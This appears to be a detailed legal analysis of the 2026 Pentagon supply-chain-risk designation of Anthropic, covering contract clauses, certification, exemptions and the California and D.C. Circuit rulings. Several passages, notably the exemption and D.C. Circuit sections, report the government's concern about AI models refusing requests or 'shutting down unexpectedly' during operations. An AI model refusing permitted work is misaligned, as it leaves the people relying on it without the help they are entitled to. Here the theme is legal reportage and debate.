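In March, while opposing Anthropic's request for an injunction in California, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban and explained what contractors could still do under the § 3252 designation. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* summarizes what the Justice Department said in its briefs and at the hearing.

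The lawyers said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor to a Pentagon prime contractor for a specific project. Contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies, they said. They could also use it under a general license as a tool for writing software, even for a Pentagon national security system. The lawyers added that the Pentagon might decide it did not want contractors to use Claude this way either, but that it could not use the § 3252 designation to forbid it.

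The point about programming mattered a great deal to industry. Labrynth, whose AI software helps with permits and compliance, told Washington Technology that it had moved its customers' products from Claude to Google's Gemini after President Trump's order. But its staff still wrote code with Claude, and its head of product called the prospect of losing Claude "a big concern." A second industry source said companies used Claude to review code or test its security without putting Claude in the finished product.

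The law explains why the Justice Department took this narrow view. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a set of instructions to contracting officers, lists what officials may do under § 3252. They may exclude a supplier that fails certain standards or ratings for supply chain risk, refuse consent to a subcontract, or direct a contractor not to consider a supplier for a subcontract. A programmer's subscription to Claude is not a subcontract in any ordinary sense.

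Davies's earlier memo was far broader, covering every defense contract. Many of those contracts don't involve a national security system, and in many of them Anthropic is not a subcontractor. If the Justice Department was right, the § 3252 designation could not support most of the memo's requirements for contractors.

The two positions are easier to reconcile after 2 April, when Davies reissued the memo without calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could then present the ban on coding with Claude as the separate instruction its lawyers had mentioned, but it would still have to put it into each contract.

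The Justice Department's statements give contractors only limited assurance, however, because they concerned the § 3252 designation, which the court suspended soon afterward. The § 4713 designation stayed in force. Mayer Brown reported in July that the government had acknowledged in court that this designation also did not restrict commercial use outside Pentagon work, but the firm did not mention a similar assurance about programming tools.

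### What the two clauses require

The Pentagon's clause for § 3252, *252.239-7018 Supply Chain Risk* (2022), requires the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk" in whatever it provides to the government. It does not require the contractor to search for a product, report it or certify that it is absent. If the Pentagon wants to know how a contractor will deal with Anthropic, a contracting officer has to ask.

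The clause also belongs only in contracts for national security systems and the technology that supports them. The definition of these systems excludes routine business applications such as payroll and logistics. The clause's definition of information technology excludes equipment a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract," which is another reason to doubt that the clause covers an ordinary office tool.

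The clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules, is much stricter. Under *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), a contractor may not provide a banned product to the government "or use [it] as part of the performance of the contract." A programmer who writes the Pentagon's software with Claude would seem to be using it that way. The FAR clause also expressly covers software and services with "embedded or incidental information technology," while the § 3252 clause leaves out incidental equipment.

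At least every three months, the contractor must search SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders under FASCSA. If an order could affect its suppliers, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry". If it finds the banned product, it must report the contract, the product and the vendor within three business days. Within another ten business days, it must file a second report explaining what it had done to keep the product out and what more it will do.

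The clause requires a contractor to inquire only into information already "in the entity's possession," and it expressly excludes any need for an audit. A prime contractor that demands a "comprehensive audit" of a subcontractor's systems and suppliers is therefore asking for more than the clause requires. Under the clause, a company that finds nothing does not have to report, whereas the memo requires every contractor to certify.

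A contractor on a Pentagon contract submits the report required by the clause through a department website and the certification required by the memo to its contracting officer, and completing one does not complete the other. The prime contractor must also include most of the clause in its subcontracts, even those for ordinary commercial products, so suppliers that may never have dealt with the Pentagon must also inquire and report.

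### Does the designation trigger the FAR clause?

All these duties depend on a "FASCSA order," and it is doubtful that the Pentagon ever issued one against Anthropic. Wiley wrote in April that the government had not issued an exclusion order under the act. But in July Mayer Brown told contractors that the § 4713 designation "may trigger" the duties to monitor, inquire, report and mitigate. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* had also advised that "certain affirmative compliance obligations persist" under § 4713 after the California injunction.

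The disagreement arises because the 2018 act created two separate powers. Under § 4713, which Hegseth used, the head of an agency can exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases on the recommendation of the agency's own officials. Under the other power, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, assesses a supplier, notifies it and recommends an order. The secretary of defense, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can then issue the order.

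The FAR clause defines a FASCSA order as one that removes products from government systems or excludes a supplier from government purchases, "as described in 41 CFR 201–1.303(d) and (e)." Those rules are part of the council's process. When DoD, GSA and NASA (2023) created the clause, they said it implemented "exclusion or removal orders" in line with the act and the council's own rule. On 2 March, before Anthropic received its letters, Mayer Brown likewise wrote that contractors would face the clause's prohibition "if the government issues a FASCSA order against Anthropic," and that such an order first required a recommendation from the council.

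The better reading of the text is that the designation alone does not trigger the clause. The opposite reading ignores the reference to the council's rules, and it would let an agency head impose through § 4713 what the act otherwise sends through the council. Still, the opposite reading is respectable. Section 4713 is part of the same act, the secretary of defense is one of the officials who can issue an order, and his letter did exclude a named supplier from the Pentagon's purchases, so a contracting officer could understandably treat it as an order. The letter's absence from SAM.gov is not conclusive, because the government can identify an unlisted order when it invites bids.

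Even if the designation were an order, it would not automatically ban Claude from older contracts. An order issued after the government has invited bids on a contract applies to that contract only once the contracting officer adds it. The duty to report applies even before then, so a contractor might have to disclose its use of Claude before it had to stop using it.

While Anthropic's request to suspend the § 4713 designation was pending, Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* advised contractors to begin the inquiry but not to notify the government immediately. The three-day deadline for notice starts when a contractor identifies the product, so if the clause did apply, a company that followed this advice and found Claude might soon have missed it. The firm was counting on the designation not lasting, which became less likely when the D.C. Circuit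 refused to suspend it in April.

JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* contrasted this confusion with the earlier ban on the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Congress wrote that ban into law, and contractors received standard clauses, dates and declarations to complete, and knew what counted as a violation. In Anthropic's case, the lawyers could not agree whether the main clause applied.

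Contractors also have to look for the clause under more than one number. The government has been rewriting the FAR, and the Pentagon told its contracting officers to use the new version of part 40. Under *FAR Overhaul*, clause 52.240-91 now covers FASCSA orders, so a company that searches its newer contracts only for 52.204-30 could miss the new clause. The definition of a FASCSA order has not changed.

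The new rules give contracting officers up to six months to add an order to an existing contract after the program office decides the contract needs it. If an office had decided this on the day of Davies's April memo, the contracting officer would have had until 2 October, three days after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude.

### Why absence is hard to prove

Some of the hardest uses of Claude to find are inside other companies' software. Suppose an employee uploads a contract to a program that summarizes documents, and the program's vendor sends the text from its own servers to Claude and returns the summary. The employer's network records would show a connection to the vendor but not to Anthropic.

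National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) pointed out that many cloud platforms and business programs offer Claude as one of several models. That complicates certification, because a company may have access to Claude through a service it bought for something else and never have used it. Some platforms let customers turn Claude off or choose another model, which could make removal simple. A vendor can also change the model behind a feature, so an answer that was accurate in July might be wrong by September.

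The vendors may not know how their own products use Anthropic's technology either. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's customers had to work out its role in their products. If they had to investigate, a buyer several steps down the supply chain had little chance of already knowing.

Use inside the company can be just as hard to detect. Departments often adopt AI tools on their own, as National Law Review noted, and some employees go directly to Claude's website. When an employee uses Claude to check a paragraph of a technical manual, help with a security test or review someone else's code, the finished work contains no component for an inspector to find. A company would need to check accounts and payment records and ask its staff, and would still depend on what they remember.

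Programmers also build on open-source code, which others, including Anthropic, publish for free. Read literally, the laboratory's notice could cover a small component of Anthropic's code that never contacts Claude and poses none of the risks the Pentagon described.

A company can't honestly promise much about suppliers it has never heard of. But a careful manager can sign a statement that the company searched particular systems on a particular date, asked its direct vendors and received certain answers. That is close to the FAR clause's "reasonable inquiry."

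### Who pays for removal?

Replacing Claude can mean rewriting a product, retesting it and delivering it late. A contractor normally recovers such costs through an equitable adjustment, which changes the contract's price or schedule to compensate for a change in the work. Mayer Brown raised the possibility of an adjustment in March, but in July it still said only that a contractor's records of added cost and delay "may support" a claim.

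The contractor first has to show that the government required the change. A written modification from a contracting officer is good evidence of that, but a questionnaire from a prime contractor is poor evidence. A company that answers a questionnaire by promising to remove Claude everywhere may appear to have made the change voluntarily. The government could also argue that a contractor whose contract includes the FAR clause had already accepted the risk of such a ban. That argument would be weaker if the designation was never a FASCSA order, so the dispute over the clause could affect who pays as well as who must report.

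Who pays for the replacement also depends on how the Pentagon pays for the work. If it reimburses a contractor's allowable costs, it may cover much of the replacement without a special claim. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor bears the cost unless it wins an adjustment. Subcontractors are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the Pentagon and must claim from the prime contractor, which may refuse to pay until it has recovered the money itself.

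### A worked example

Imagine a small software company in July 2026. As a subcontractor, it writes a program that the Air Force uses to order spare parts. It also analyzes satellite images for NASA under a separate contract and sells scheduling software to hospitals. Its programmers use Claude for all three. Everyone in the company also uses a document-search program whose vendor sends some questions to Claude.

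Ordering spare parts is a logistics task, so the Air Force program is probably not a national security system, and the § 3252 clause should not be in that contract. Suppose the contract does contain the FAR clause. The programmers use Claude to write what the company delivers, and the staff use the search program to look up the Air Force's requirements, so both count as use in performing the contract. If the § 4713 designation is a FASCSA order, the company must report both uses within three business days of identifying them. If the designation is not a FASCSA order, the company can wait for an instruction that changes its contract, although it would be wise to start looking for substitutes.

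The company can keep using Claude for its NASA contract if the Pentagon isn't funding the work. Civilian contracts normally follow orders from the secretary of homeland security, and the § 4713 designation applies only to Pentagon contracts. The California court had also suspended the president's order to civilian agencies. If the Pentagon is funding the work, the rules let it decide which orders apply. The company can also use Claude for the hospitals.

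Now three requests arrive:

| Request | What the company can truthfully answer |
|---|---|
| Two boxes, covering only the Air Force contract | "Does not," once the programmers on that project have stopped using Claude and the search program no longer sends their questions to it |
| A report of Anthropic products on any company system | It uses Claude for NASA and the hospitals, which it can explain is outside its Air Force work |
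| Audited absence, or a plan for complete removal | Neither, unless it is willing to give up Claude for every customer |

The form allows only two answers, that the company doesn't use Anthropic's technology or that it has removed all of it. The company should offer a third answer limited to the Air Force contract. It could state that it has moved that project to another coding tool, that its search vendor has confirmed in writing that Claude is switched off for the project's employees, and that other teams still use Claude for civilian work.

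The company would then have to keep its hospital work separate from its Air Force work. If its programmers use Claude to write a calendar feature for the hospitals and later copy it into the Air Force program, the company has arguably used Claude on the Air Force contract after certifying otherwise. It is less clear whether the company can keep code that Claude wrote for the Air Force before July. That code runs without contacting Anthropic, so ending the use of Claude should normally be enough, but it would be safer to get an answer from the contracting officer, through the prime contractor, before signing.

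If the prime contractor insists on complete removal, the company may give up Claude to keep the Air Force work. It might recover the cost of changing the spare-parts program if the Air Force ordered that change. It would have no obvious claim for the time its programmers lose on the hospitals' software, because no law or government contract required it to stop using Claude there.

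## Who can get an exemption, and how?

Only a component of the Pentagon can ask for an exemption from Davies's order, and only Davies can grant one. The component has to show that it needs an Anthropic product for a critical mission, that nothing else will work, and that it has a plan to limit the risk. A contractor that depends on Claude has to persuade a military customer to apply.

Under the March memo, as quoted by CBS News, Davies would consider an exemption only for "mission-critical activities" that directly support national security operations, and only if the component had no viable alternative. The component also had to submit "a comprehensive risk mitigation plan for approval." The rule apparently carried over into the April memo, which Breaking Defense found almost identical. If so, a component needed an exemption only to keep using Claude after 29 September.

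### What a component has to show

Davies promised only to consider requests that meet her conditions. A component could meet all of them and she could still refuse.

The requirement of "rare and extraordinary circumstances" is awkward for an applicant because rarity depends on what others request. If six commands use the same Claude tool for the same work, each may have a good case, but their circumstances are no longer rare. Davies could refuse all six or treat their shared problem as one extraordinary circumstance. The requirement seems to exclude the usual difficulties of changing software, such as retraining staff or rewriting a program.

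The quoted conditions don't define "mission-critical", but the term excludes uses that are merely convenient. It describes an activity, so a component probably can't get an exemption for a whole platform just because one of its functions is vital. A headquarters might keep Claude for sorting intelligence reports but lose it for drafting briefings in the same program. Most commanders think their own missions are critical, and it is unclear how far Davies would defer to them.

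The activity must also be "directly supporting national security operations." That should exclude payroll and recruiting, and probably using Claude to write code for a system that others will operate. Planning ammunition deliveries to a unit in combat is harder to classify, because it is logistics but the operation fails without it. Davies could have borrowed a defined term from the purchasing rules. *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* defines a "national security system" to include anything "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions" but not routine logistics. Davies's phrase is similar but not identical, so a component can't tell whether the exclusion of routine logistics applies.

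The condition that "no viable alternative exists" became harder to meet as the months passed. In March, no other company's models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems. By September, Vincent reported, Under Secretary Michael was telling reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and is not a neutral judge, but a component seeking an exemption would still have had to explain why its own work was different. It could have cited his added comment that each model has "different attributes depending on the mission."

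An alternative can be viable even if it is worse than Claude. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, partly because the Pentagon's platform lacked agents and links to other software. That gap would not justify an exemption for most work, but it might for a warning that commanders need within the hour. The condition also doesn't specify whether the alternative has to be another AI model. Analysts read intelligence reports themselves before 2024, and if going back to that counts as viable, very few requests could succeed.

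The quoted conditions also don't list what the risk mitigation plan should contain. A component could draw on undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to that evidence, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an installed one, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model on tasks resembling real work before approving it. A component could therefore promise to keep the version it had already tested, accept no replacement without new tests, have people check the results and keep a fallback ready.

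Such a plan would largely address the fear that Anthropic might tamper with a later model. It would do less about hackers or about Claude refusing a request during an operation, and a component would have to guess which of these dangers Davies had in mind. Guessing became harder after the April memo, in which she stopped calling Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk" but apparently still asked for a plan to reduce the risk.

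### How a contractor finds a sponsor

The ban covers contractors' defense work, but the exemption is for "the requesting Component." A supplier might not know exemptions exist. General Atomics' April letter to its suppliers includes the ban and the 180-day deadline but doesn't mention exemptions.

A subcontractor that wanted an exemption would probably have to start with its prime contractor, which would ask the contracting officer. The officer would then have to persuade the office that uses the product to send the request up through its component to Davies. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, would presumably have to go through the Air Force. The removal order took 98 days to get from Davies to the laboratory's contractors. A request might move faster, but a contractor that first heard of the ban in July had little time to seek an exemption.

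The contractor mainly contributes evidence. In March, Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) advised companies to look for substitutes and document any technical differences from Claude. It also advised those with Claude in mission-critical systems to tell their contracting officers how badly a change would disrupt the work. This was general advice about the designation, but a component would need the same facts to show that it had no viable alternative.

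The sponsor's interests may differ from the contractor's. A component wants the mission to continue and may not care which company does the work. If a competitor sells a similar product without Claude, that product may be the viable alternative, and the contractor's request for help could lead the component to change suppliers.

Mayer Brown described prime contractors' forms, some of which include a "removal and risk-mitigation plan" that looks like an exemption request but commits the subcontractor to remove all Anthropic technology by a fixed date. A company hoping to keep Claude under an exemption shouldn't sign one without saying so. Even with an exemption, the company would still have to certify full compliance to the Pentagon, and it would be wise to get the exemption in writing and cite it in the certification.

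### What the rule leaves open

Exemptions are temporary, and Alper reported that they could extend the use of Claude past the six-month phase-out. But neither Alper nor CBS News reported a maximum length or any rule on renewal. A two-month exemption gives a component time to finish replacing Claude, but if Davies could renew the exemption every year, the component might stop looking for a replacement.

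In June, President Trump set firmer limits on a related kind of exception. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, including the policy that no company should be able to disable a model the military depends on. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, but must personally report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), these waivers would cover the National Security Agency's reported use of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's newer models. The memorandum's limits on waivers don't automatically apply to Davies's exemptions.

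It is also unclear whether a component could keep using Claude while Davies considered its request. The cautious assumption is that the 180-day deadline applied until she approved it. A component that applied in May could not show that no alternative would exist by the end of September, but if it waited until September, it might not get an answer before the deadline.

The reported rule includes no appeal. A component could presumably complain to Hegseth, who is Davies's superior, but a contractor could not force it to. The reported rule also doesn't require anyone to publish exemptions or tell Congress about them. Unless decisions are published, applicants can't learn from earlier cases what "viable" or "directly" means.

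### How two other bans handle exceptions

The government has written exceptions into other bans on suppliers. There is one for FASCSA orders, which apply to contractors through clause 52.204-30, and one for Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act. Section 889 bars agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, and from contracting with companies that use it.

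| | Exemption from Davies's order | Waiver of a FASCSA order | Waiver of Section 889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A component | An agency; a contractor may ask its contracting officer to pursue one | A government office, such as a contracting office |
| Who decides | The CIO | The official who issued the order, who for a Pentagon order is the secretary of defense | The head of the agency, or separately the director of national intelligence |
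| What the applicant must show | A mission-critical activity, direct support of national security operations and no viable alternative | A "compelling justification," such as harm to mission-critical functions | For the agency head, a "compelling justification" for more time |
| What the applicant must submit | A risk mitigation plan | Any other measures to reduce the risk | For the agency head, a full inventory of the banned equipment and a plan to phase it out |
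| Time limit | Temporary, with no reported maximum | None fixed, but the waiver can cover just the time needed to comply | For the agency head's waivers, August 2021 or August 2022, depending on the ban |

Contractors have more of a role under the FASCSA clause, which gives them a formal way to ask for a waiver. When the government adds a new order to a contract, the contractor can request one by identifying the product and its supplier and explaining why it uses the product. But here too the contractor needs the agency's support, because the contracting officer can decide not to pursue the request. If the officer does pursue it, the agency submits it to the official who issued the order, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2305 Waivers*.

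The test is also easier because the agency has to give a compelling reason but doesn't have to prove that no alternative exists. It can ask for a waiver of part of an order, or one that lasts only for the time "before compliance with the order is practicable."

This waiver may not apply to Claude. It lifts a FASCSA order, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under § 4713 is probably not one. Contractors could not expect a waiver under the other designation either, because § 3252 "does not contemplate waivers," as Mayer Brown wrote in early March. If a court did treat the § 4713 designation as a FASCSA order, a contractor might need both an exemption from Davies and a waiver from Hegseth for the same product.

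Under Section 889, as under Davies's rule, a government office applies for the exemption, but under Section 889 it asks for more time to finish a removal. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2104 Waivers*, an agency head could grant such a waiver only once. Waivers of the ban on buying the equipment had to end by 13 August 2021, and waivers of the ban on contracting with its users by 13 August 2022.

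Before waiving the ban on contracting with users, an agency had to consult the intelligence director's office. It also had to give 15 days' notice to that office and to the interagency council that handles supply chain threats. Within 30 days of approval, Congress received the inventory, the phase-out plan, and the agency's statement that the waiver would not materially increase the risk to national security. In an emergency, the agency could skip the advance notice and report afterward. Nobody has reported a comparable emergency route in Davies's rule.

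The intelligence director can waive Section 889 under a separate power if doing so serves national security. The Pentagon received such a waiver in 2020. It was due to expire on 30 September, but the director could extend it after a further review, according to Lange and Petrov (2020).

Davies set a stricter test than Section 889 for getting an exemption, but apparently a looser one for ending it. An office seeking more time under Section 889 had to explain how it would remove the equipment. A component could meet the requirement for a "risk mitigation plan" by explaining how it would keep using Claude safely, unless Davies also insisted on a removal date.

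### Was the exemption an admission that removal is hard?

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer interviewed by Alper, called the memo a "recognition of the fact that it's really hard for most vendors" to certify that they have removed Anthropic's technology from their whole supply chain. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests."

Turner was right about the difficulty, but the exemption does little for the vendors he had in mind, who can't prove that their products contain none of Anthropic's open-source code. A product might run just as well without the code, which would mean a viable alternative exists. The vendor also can't write a plan to manage code it hasn't found. A rule that accepted a reasonable search or excluded harmless code would have helped these vendors much more. Turner may have been thinking of waivers under the contract clauses, which are separate from Davies's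 exemptions.

His prediction of many requests is easier to defend. Even if narrow conditions mean that few requests succeed, vague ones let many people believe they qualify. But to request an exemption, a component had to tell Davies that it couldn't manage without Claude, after Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal. Some commanders may have preferred using a worse program to making that request.

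The exemption alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon was admitting removal would be difficult, because bans like this usually have exceptions and someone who expected an easy removal would probably have included one too. But its wording suggests that the Pentagon was worried about its own operations, which is understandable because much of its classified AI work depended on Claude in March.

The exemption is more awkward for the Pentagon's legal case. Hegseth had to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which ones the department had considered. Yet a few days later Davies was prepared to accept a risk mitigation plan for some of the military's most important work. If a plan could make using Claude tolerable there, the department should at least have considered whether one could work elsewhere. The Pentagon could answer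 that it would be tolerating a serious risk only because stopping would be worse, which is a fair answer for a short emergency but less convincing for an exemption with no fixed end.

### Exemptions for the systems to clear first

Davies told officials to prioritize removing Anthropic's products from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. The components running those systems could also have the best claim to an exemption, because they would find it easiest to show that their work was mission-critical.

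The two instructions are consistent if the priority means which systems to start with. A unit that starts with its missile defense system has the most time to find a replacement, and if it can't find one, it can show Davies what it tried. Leaving the critical systems until last would probably have led to more exemptions, because units would have reached the deadline without knowing much about whether other models worked.

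The order to remove Claude from the highest-priority systems first conflicts with protecting the mission when a replacement exists but isn't ready. Removing Claude at once may weaken the mission, while waiting leaves Claude in one of the systems Davies most wanted to clear. The reported instruction gives no earlier deadline for these systems, so a commander could wait for some of the 180 days without needing an exemption. After that, Davies would have to weigh the risk of keeping Claude in an important system against the harm of interrupting an important mission, and the order to clear these systems first doesn't help her decide.

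### One request, condition by condition

In a fictional example from August 2026, a combatant command requests an exemption. It watches for missile launches with a contractor's program, in which Claude reads intelligence reports in several languages and flags signs that launchers are moving. The staff also use the program to draft weekly briefings. The contractor has rebuilt the program on another company's model. The new version works well except in one language, where it misses a third of the warnings that Claude catches. The contractor expects to fix this by the end of November, two months after the Pentagon's deadline.

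The contractor gives its test results to the contracting officer, and the command decides to apply for an exemption. It should leave out the briefings, since they aren't mission-critical and the new version can write them. The case for flagging launchers is much stronger because the warnings go straight to officers who decide whether to move troops or prepare to intercept a missile, so the support is direct. The case would be weaker if the same reports went into a monthly study.

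The command would have a stronger case for an exemption if it cited the situation it faces, for example that the launchers belong to a country the United States is fighting, because a late software project is not an extraordinary circumstance.

If the request fails, the most likely reason is that the command has an alternative to Claude. The new version handles all but one of the languages, so the command should ask to keep Claude only for that one. It then has to explain why linguists can't read the reports in that language until November. If it has four linguists, needs 20 and can't find more, its case is strong, but if another command can lend it 16, Davies could reasonably conclude that it has a viable alternative. Under a rule like Section 889's, the number of linguists would matter much less, because the command would be asking for two more months and offering a phase-out plan.

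For the risk mitigation plan, the command could keep the version of Claude it has already tested and run the new model alongside it. Linguists would check every warning and a daily sample of the reports that Claude did not flag. The command would switch Claude off on 30 November, or sooner if the new model caught as many warnings as Claude.

Davies could still refuse the exemption. If she hasn't answered by 29 September, the command should be ready to switch to the weaker version. Even if she grants the exemption, it might not be enough if the contractor's license for Claude runs out in October. An exemption lifts Davies's order to remove Claude, but the § 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit upheld on 25 September, separately excludes Anthropic from Pentagon purchases.

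## What did the courts change?

No court stopped the removal that Davies ordered in her April memo. In California, Judge Lin struck down the § 3252 designation and found the Pentagon's original orders to stop using Claude unlawful, but she let the department drop Claude by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation, which covers contractors' work for the Pentagon.

| Ruling | The designation | The Pentagon's own use of Claude | Contractors |
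|---|---|---|---|
| California, 26 March (effective 2 April) | Suspended under § 3252 | The Pentagon may change suppliers | Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic suspended |
| D.C. Circuit, 8 April | Still in force under § 4713 | No duty to keep Claude | Anthropic still excluded from Pentagon work |
| California, 27 August | Struck down under § 3252 | The Pentagon may still change suppliers, but its original orders were unlawful | Hegseth's ban struck down |
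| D.C. Circuit, 25 September | Upheld under § 4713 | Removal may continue | Anthropic still excluded from Pentagon work |

### The California case

Anthropic challenged three measures in California: President Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended all three with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order granted to a plaintiff that will probably win. She thought the measures looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation," according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. She also expected Anthropic to win its claims about fair procedure and the limits of § 3252.

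The injunction returned both sides to their positions on 27 February, before the posts. A component could still replace Claude because it preferred another product, and a contracting officer could still negotiate a contract change, but neither could rely on the posts or the § 3252 designation to do so.

The removal order applied to contractors without interruption, because Davies replaced the March memo with the April memo on the day the injunction took effect. But a contracting officer who had cited only § 3252 now needed another legal basis.

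The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. It had little reason to hurry, since it could keep replacing Claude under the injunction. In August it asked Lin to pause her final order for seven days. She refused, pointing out that the government had complied with the injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm.

That final order followed her ruling of 27 August, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway, not just that it could have.

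The government argued that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and the penalties came the day after Amodei publicly refused to drop the last two limits.

The government has more freedom to react to speech as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that this extra freedom didn't apply because the measures went far beyond ending a contract. They shut Anthropic out of every federal agency and pressed private companies to shun it. But she didn't think the government's freedom as a customer was unlimited, either. At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

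Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation. The company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it had access to Claude on military systems. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping the notice, since the Pentagon decides when to put a new model into use.

The Pentagon had broken its own procedures too. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which less severe measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what Hegseth or Congress would have done with fuller information.

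Lin found that Anthropic had not proved one of its arguments, that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. A president might therefore be able to order a similar removal for reasons unrelated to a company's speech.

### What Lin's ruling meant for the two memos

Lin came closest to ruling on Davies's order in a short passage about 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which bars agencies from issuing orders that the law does not authorize. She held that eight civilian agencies had violated it by ending their use of Claude because of Trump's post. She wrote that the Pentagon "did the same," relying on Hegseth's post and the designation.

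For the details, the judge referred back to an earlier part of her ruling, where the only removal order described is the March memo. She therefore seems to have found the memo unlawful, at least as an order to stop using Claude.

Lin did not mention the April memo, which by then had been in force for almost five months. A contractor could have argued that the memo was Davies's first order with one phrase removed, and that if the first order was part of an unlawful punishment, rewording it did not change the motive. This is a serious argument because Lin's ruling depended largely on motive.

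I would not have advised a contractor to rely on it.

The injunction had expressly allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude, and the § 4713 designation gave the Pentagon a separate legal basis for excluding Anthropic. Lin also accepted that the government had complied with her injunction during months when the Pentagon was carrying out the April memo.

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the final order permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged but left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI provider.

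*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael wrote on X on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defense industrial base. A day earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Axios, "We trust Anthropic." Michael was right that one designation survived, but his post could suggest that it covered everything defense companies do. The government had told the courts that it covered only their Pentagon work.

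### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later, deciding only which side a delay would hurt more.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They did not want to make the Pentagon keep using Claude, "whether directly or through contractors."

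The judges' worry is less convincing for the Pentagon's own systems, because Lin had just shown that a court could suspend a designation without making the department keep using Claude. It is more convincing for contractors, because without the designation the Pentagon would have had fewer ways to stop a prime contractor from using Anthropic as a supplier.

According to the order, the Pentagon had barred contractors from using Anthropic "as a subcontractor on work performed for the Department," but they could use Claude for other customers. MeriTalk described the ban more broadly, as a ban on using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. The judges did not settle whether the ban covered programmers who write military software with Claude.

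The judges asked both sides whether the Pentagon had taken any specific "covered procurement action," such as excluding Anthropic from a purchase. If it had only declared a risk, the court might have had nothing to review yet. The judges later decided the case on its merits, so they must have been satisfied that they had something to review.

The court heard arguments on 19 May. On 3 June Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). The court combined the two cases.

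On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. The main dispute was over the phrase "otherwise manipulate," which follows sabotage, malicious functions and data theft in § 4713's list of risks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model to deny its customer a function.

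The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions," but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, which describe hostile and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

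Her objection is strong, because software licenses often restrict what customers may do, and most AI models refuse some requests. The majority's definition could make many ordinary suppliers eligible for exclusion. The requirement to rule out less intrusive measures may not protect them much, since the majority let Hegseth meet it without examining each contractor's use of Claude. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, similarly complained about the uncertainty for vendors.

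The majority mentioned Davies's March memo in its account of the facts. Bot Mutiny reports that the memo ordered removal "as soon as practical," and within 180 days at the latest. A component that could replace Claude in a month was therefore not supposed to take the full 180 days.

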